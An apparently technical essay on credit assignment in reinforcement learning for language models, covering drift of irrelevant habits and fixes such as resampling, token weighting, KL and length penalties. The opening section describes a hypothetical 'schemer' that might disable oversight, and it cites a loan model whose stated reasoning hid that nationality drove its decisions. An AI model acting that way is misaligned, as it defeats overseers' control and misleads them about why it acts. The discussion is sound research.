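Neutral habits also matter for predicting an AI system's motivations. The *behavioral selection model* treats training as a selection process. It predicts motivations based on which *cognitive patterns* (internal patterns that influence what the system does) lead to actions that increase the patterns' own influence. For example, training tends to strengthen a pattern that leads to rewarded actions, which makes that pattern more likely to guide the system after training.

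Three kinds of pattern can do well under this selection:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants influence as a means to some long-term goal.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower aims that earned reward in training, such as passing tests and pleasing the user.

All three can behave identically during training but very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance, while a kludge would be less likely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently. The model's proponents note that it leaves out other influences on motives, especially a system's own reflection.

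If two motives always produce the same actions in training, reward can't favor one over the other, but one can still end up stronger. Suppose two internal signals always agree during training and feed into the same logit, each through its own adjustable weight. The first signal has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.5. An update changes each weight in proportion to its signal's strength, and that change is multiplied by the signal's strength again when the logit is computed. The first signal therefore accounts for $1^2/(1^2+0.5^2)$, or 80%, of the change in the logit, although both signals predicted the reward equally well.

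If the signals later disagree, the first will have more influence because of how the network represented the two signals before training. The rewards contain no information about that representation, so knowing which behavior earns reward is not enough to predict the first signal's greater influence.

Some lasting patterns may never have helped the system earn reward. They may have been present from the start, arisen through drift, or spread from useful patterns through shared parameters. The written reasoning also may not show what determined a decision. The loan model's reasoning cited income, employment and education, but the applicant's nationality determined almost every decision.

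## Which training changes reduce credit for irrelevant actions?

An irrelevant habit can come from batch noise, shared parameters or a biased update, and fixing one of these causes may not fix the others. Preventing new habits is easier than removing old ones, because removal requires a training signal that makes the habit less likely.

### Larger groups and smaller steps

Smaller steps and larger groups both slow random drift. In the one-logit example, a 90% habit took about 38,000 updates to form with groups of 16 and would take about 300,000 with groups of 128.

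RLOO's leave-one-out baseline removes nearly as much noise as a perfect baseline. If 90% of answers are right and the group size is 16, the mean squared weight is 0.096, compared with 0.09 for a perfect baseline.

These changes don't move the policy back toward its starting point. If the model already has a strong habit, smaller updates make that habit last longer.

Larger groups also take more compute. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with groups of 16 and 128. With the larger groups, each step took eight times as much compute, while accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 91.5% to 91.9% for one model and fell from 89.0% to 87.5% for another. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the larger groups may still have reduced arbitrary habits.

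### Resampling from an intermediate point

However large the group, GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimate a separate advantage for each reasoning step:

1. The model writes a response, which the algorithm splits into steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model receives the text so far and finishes it nine times.
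3. The share of right answers among the nine is an estimate of the chance of success from that point.
4. The estimate after a step minus the estimate before it is the step's advantage, which applies to every token in the step.

If six of nine continuations sampled from just before a step are correct, and all nine sampled from just after it are correct, the step's advantage is about 0.33. Most steps had little or no advantage. The algorithm uses these extra continuations only to estimate advantages and doesn't train on them.

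An irrelevant opener has a true advantage of zero, but its estimated advantage is noisy. If the model is right 90% of the time, estimating the success rate from nine continuations at each end of the opener gives each estimate a standard error of 0.1. The mean squared advantage is then 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary advantage with a perfect baseline, so drift takes 4.5 times as long. In general, $K$ continuations at each end multiply the ordinary mean square by $2/K$. With only one at each end, the opener would drift faster than with an ordinary baseline.

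VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of math problems. Its training iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. Even so, both models reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time. For most of training, the network that PPO uses to predict returns did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

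Resampling makes credit through context less noisy but doesn't remove it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, warns that these estimates aren't necessarily causal effects, because feeding text back into a model may not exactly reproduce its original state. It recommends reporting how much repeated estimates differ.

### Resampling at fewer points

Resampling at more points takes more compute, so later methods resample at fewer. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates an advantage for each segment of text and applies it only to the tokens at certain cut points, where most of the change in value should occur. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) resamples at a single intermediate position.

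*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) uses entropy to find candidate positions, then compares the outcomes of several continuations from the same text. The comparison is necessary because entropy alone is a poor measure of credit. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the information a token carries about the outcome can't exceed the entropy at that position. Predictable tokens therefore can't deserve much credit, but unpredictable tokens may still be irrelevant. An even choice between "Well" and "So" has the highest possible entropy for two options and carries no information about the outcome, so giving extra weight to high-entropy positions would amplify the noise on this choice.

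In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use another language model to compare successful and failed attempts at a task and pick one short segment of a successful attempt that may have caused it to succeed. The agent being trained then finishes the task eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If the success rate is higher from after the segment, the algorithm adds the difference to the segment's advantage.

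On a search task, 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments that judge models picked showed an increase, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments. Giving ordinary GRPO the same number of extra attempts produced no consistent improvement.

The method is biased because it ignores decreases in success rate. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the agent succeeds half the time from both its start and its end. Chance differences then give the segment an average bonus of about 0.10. This bonus would cancel out across alternative actions if the choice of segment didn't depend on its content. But the judge picks segments that look decisive, so an action that only looks decisive can get positive expected credit.

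Qian and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at 90% of its length, have the model finish it eight times, and replace the original reward with the average reward of the eight completions. This removes some of the luck in how a response ends, but it doesn't identify irrelevant tokens, because all the tokens in the response still share one advantage.

### Masking and replaying tokens

Running the model again on existing text often takes less compute than generating new continuations. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) replace each token of a response in turn with a padding token and measure how much the probabilities of the final answer change. They then shift advantage from tokens with little effect to influential ones, keeping the total unchanged. A faster version approximates all these effects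 with a single gradient calculation.

Random token weights gave no improvement over GRPO, so the ranking seems to matter. However, the ranking measures influence on the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. It can also miss redundant information. If two passages contain the same fact, masking a token in either one may not change the answer, even though the model needs the fact.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies training with several rewards at once. For each reward, the model computes the probabilities of the tokens in its response with and without the information used to check that response, such as the correct database query. Tokens whose probabilities change most get a larger weight on that reward's advantage. Shuffling these weights among the tokens eliminated the method's improvement.

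In text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, 26% to 29% of the tokens accounted for 80% of this relevance measure for a reward. For tool calls, 13% to 15% of the tokens accounted for 80%. These figures describe changes in the model's predictions, not measured effects on the reward, so they don't prove that the other tokens were irrelevant.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, target redundant reasoning. A language model labels how each step depends on earlier ones, and the algorithm passes credit backward from the final answer along these links. A step gets no credit when a later step only repeats it, and little if no later step uses it. Credit also depends on whether the step made the correct answer more likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method used 8% to 31% fewer reasoning tokens than GRPO.

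The table compares the improvements over GRPO. The studies used different models and tasks, so the numbers don't rank the methods.

| Method | Improvement over GRPO | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 3.9 and 1.0 points on AIME 2026, for two models | About twice the computation for generating responses |
| Jung and colleagues | 5.4 and 4.3 points on average across three agent tasks | 2% to 17% more generated tokens, plus the judge |
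| Li and colleagues, masking | 2.4 and 2.2 points on average in math | 4.2 times the update time |
| Li and colleagues, gradient version | 1.9 points on average in math, for both models | 1.4 times the update time |
| Zhai and colleagues | 3.2 and 2.2 points on average in text-to-SQL | Training steps 10% to 20% longer than with uniform credit |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2.0 to 3.7 points on four math benchmarks | A language model labels the links between steps |

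Qian and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test scores for each method, so their accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic.

### How token weights can bias the update

Giving a useless passage less weight makes the updates to its probability smaller but doesn't by itself make the passage less common. Yet Zhou and colleagues' traces became shorter, and Zhai and colleagues' smaller text-to-SQL model wrote responses 40% shorter than with uniform credit, possibly because the weights depend on what the model wrote, which violates the condition for zero expected credit.

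Suppose a model is partway through a promising solution, with an average advantage of 0.2 from that point. Half the time it repeats itself, which gets a weight of 0.5, and otherwise it moves on, which gets a weight of 1.5. Neither choice affects the answer. With a step size of 1, the expected change in the logit for repeating is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (0.5 - 1.5) = -0.05$$

Training therefore discourages repetition. But if the solution is going badly and the average advantage is $-0.2$, the same weights encourage repetition, because they penalize it less than other actions. Neither paper tests whether this explains the shorter responses.

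Some methods deliberately bias the update. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) found that 33% to 40% of the tokens with positive credit belonged to redundant searches or to attempts that reached the right answer without finding evidence for it. Its method uses fixed rules to favor searches up to the first one that finds the answer and to discourage later ones. The correction changes a token's advantage by at most 10%, but it adds up over many updates because it always pushes useful searches in the same direction.

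For a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of correct answers backed by retrieved evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. The rules work because a program can check whether a search result contains the answer, but most other kinds of filler are harder to identify.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

COCOA, a training method from Meulemans and colleagues, uses their contribution coefficient, which measures how much an action changes the chance of reward. The coefficient is zero for an irrelevant opener such as "Well". COCOA multiplies each later reward by this coefficient and updates the probabilities of all available actions, not only the one taken. With exact coefficients, it doesn't push the probability of an irrelevant opener up or down in any episode, so no noise accumulates.

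In practice, the coefficients have to be learned, so COCOA trains a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the reward. Suppose the openers are equally likely, but the classifier wrongly gives "Well" a 52% probability after a right answer. The coefficients are then 0.04 for "Well" and $-0.04$ for "So". With right answers 90% of the time and a step size of 1, the expected change in the logit is 0.018, the same as if "Well" raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. A larger batch wouldn't remove this error.

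The experiments used small artificial environments. In one, an agent had to pick up a key at the start, collect apples with random rewards along the way, and then use the key to open a door to a treasure. As the distance between the key and the door grew, agents trained with other methods collected the treasure less often, while COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable.

Applying this idea to language models is difficult. He et al. consider direct estimates infeasible without alternative continuations or an extra model. An earlier method, which measures how much an action contributes to reaching a later state, wouldn't help either. Meulemans et al. prove that it is equivalent to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. This is true of text because the state contains every earlier token.

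### Spread through shared parameters

Even perfect credit estimates wouldn't stop a habit from spreading through shared parameters, as "Well" did in the two-parameter example.

Li and colleagues' weighting still lets updates for important tokens change the parameters associated with irrelevant tokens, although they describe it as "effectively freezing" those parameters. Moving more of the advantage to important tokens could even increase these changes.

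### A pull toward the original policy

Unlike the noise-reduction methods, a KL penalty pulls drifting choices back toward a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a two-way choice that doesn't affect the reward, the expected change in the logit becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = -\alpha\beta\, p(1-p)\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the logit in the reference model.

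The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, greatly affects how far the probability of an irrelevant opener drifts. In the one-logit model with a step size of 0.1, GRPO groups of 16 and a reference probability of 50%, the probability of "Well" would typically stay between about 35% and 65% with $\beta = 0.01$. With $\beta = 0.001$, one of the openers would have a probability above 90% about 60% of the time in the long run.

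The penalty can also reverse spillover. In the two-parameter example, the second parameter affects only "Well", so the penalty can change that parameter to bring "Well" back to 50% while the model keeps checking its arithmetic. In a real network, this works only if the parameters can change the two behaviors separately.

The penalty also limits useful changes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model in this example would never check its arithmetic more than about 95% of the time, even though checking raises its chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. The penalty also pulls the model back toward any bad habits it had before reinforcement learning, such as padding its solutions.

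There is little evidence on how much this penalty helps in language models. When Liu and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.005 in ordinary search-agent training, average accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.6%. They didn't report whether the stronger penalty reduced useless habits.

### A cost on length

A length penalty makes useless text affect the reward, because each extra token lowers it. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and the model can add a 100-token passage that doesn't affect its answer. Adding the passage lowers the reward by 0.01, as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Training then discourages the passage, even if the model already adds it often.

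A per-token penalty does not affect the choice between "Well" and "So" if both are one token long. It also discourages useful text whose benefit is smaller than the penalty, such as a 100-token check that raises accuracy by only half a point.

The main argument for a length cost is that rewarding only the answer gives a model no reason to be brief. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a right answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Several experiments suggest that models can write much less without becoming less accurate:

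- *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty on math problems. Training without one already shortened responses, probably because both versions had a limit of 4,096 tokens. The penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy.
- In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty improved both accuracy and efficiency on a task that involved finding flaws in stories. The paper suggests that such a penalty would be harder to balance for long-form writing.
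- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, cut output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods for shortening responses. They used a simple cutoff and argue that earlier losses of accuracy came from poor optimization, not from the simplicity of the penalty. They also changed the normalization, clipping and sampling, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

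The main argument against a length penalty is that it applies to the whole response, regardless of which steps are redundant. It can also reward guessing. When Qian and colleagues resampled the last part of short, correct responses to hard problems, the new endings' average accuracy was as low as 74%. Rewarding such responses for being short reinforces reasoning that reached the right answer partly by luck.

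A length penalty also encourages a model to work through steps internally whenever it can, so a reader sees less of the reasoning behind an answer.

GRPO can greatly amplify even a tiny length penalty. If every response in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by their standard deviation then makes these differences as large as those between right and wrong answers, however small the penalty per token. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this may contribute to the early "length collapse" that some training methods try to prevent. The survey describes limits on the reward for short answers and penalties that adjust to the model's accuracy.

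Other designs apply the length penalty only to correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that this can make training more stable. Qian and colleagues reward brevity only when resampling suggests that the reasoning is reliable. Across the lengths they tested, this gave higher accuracy than GRPO with an ordinary length penalty at the same number of tokens.
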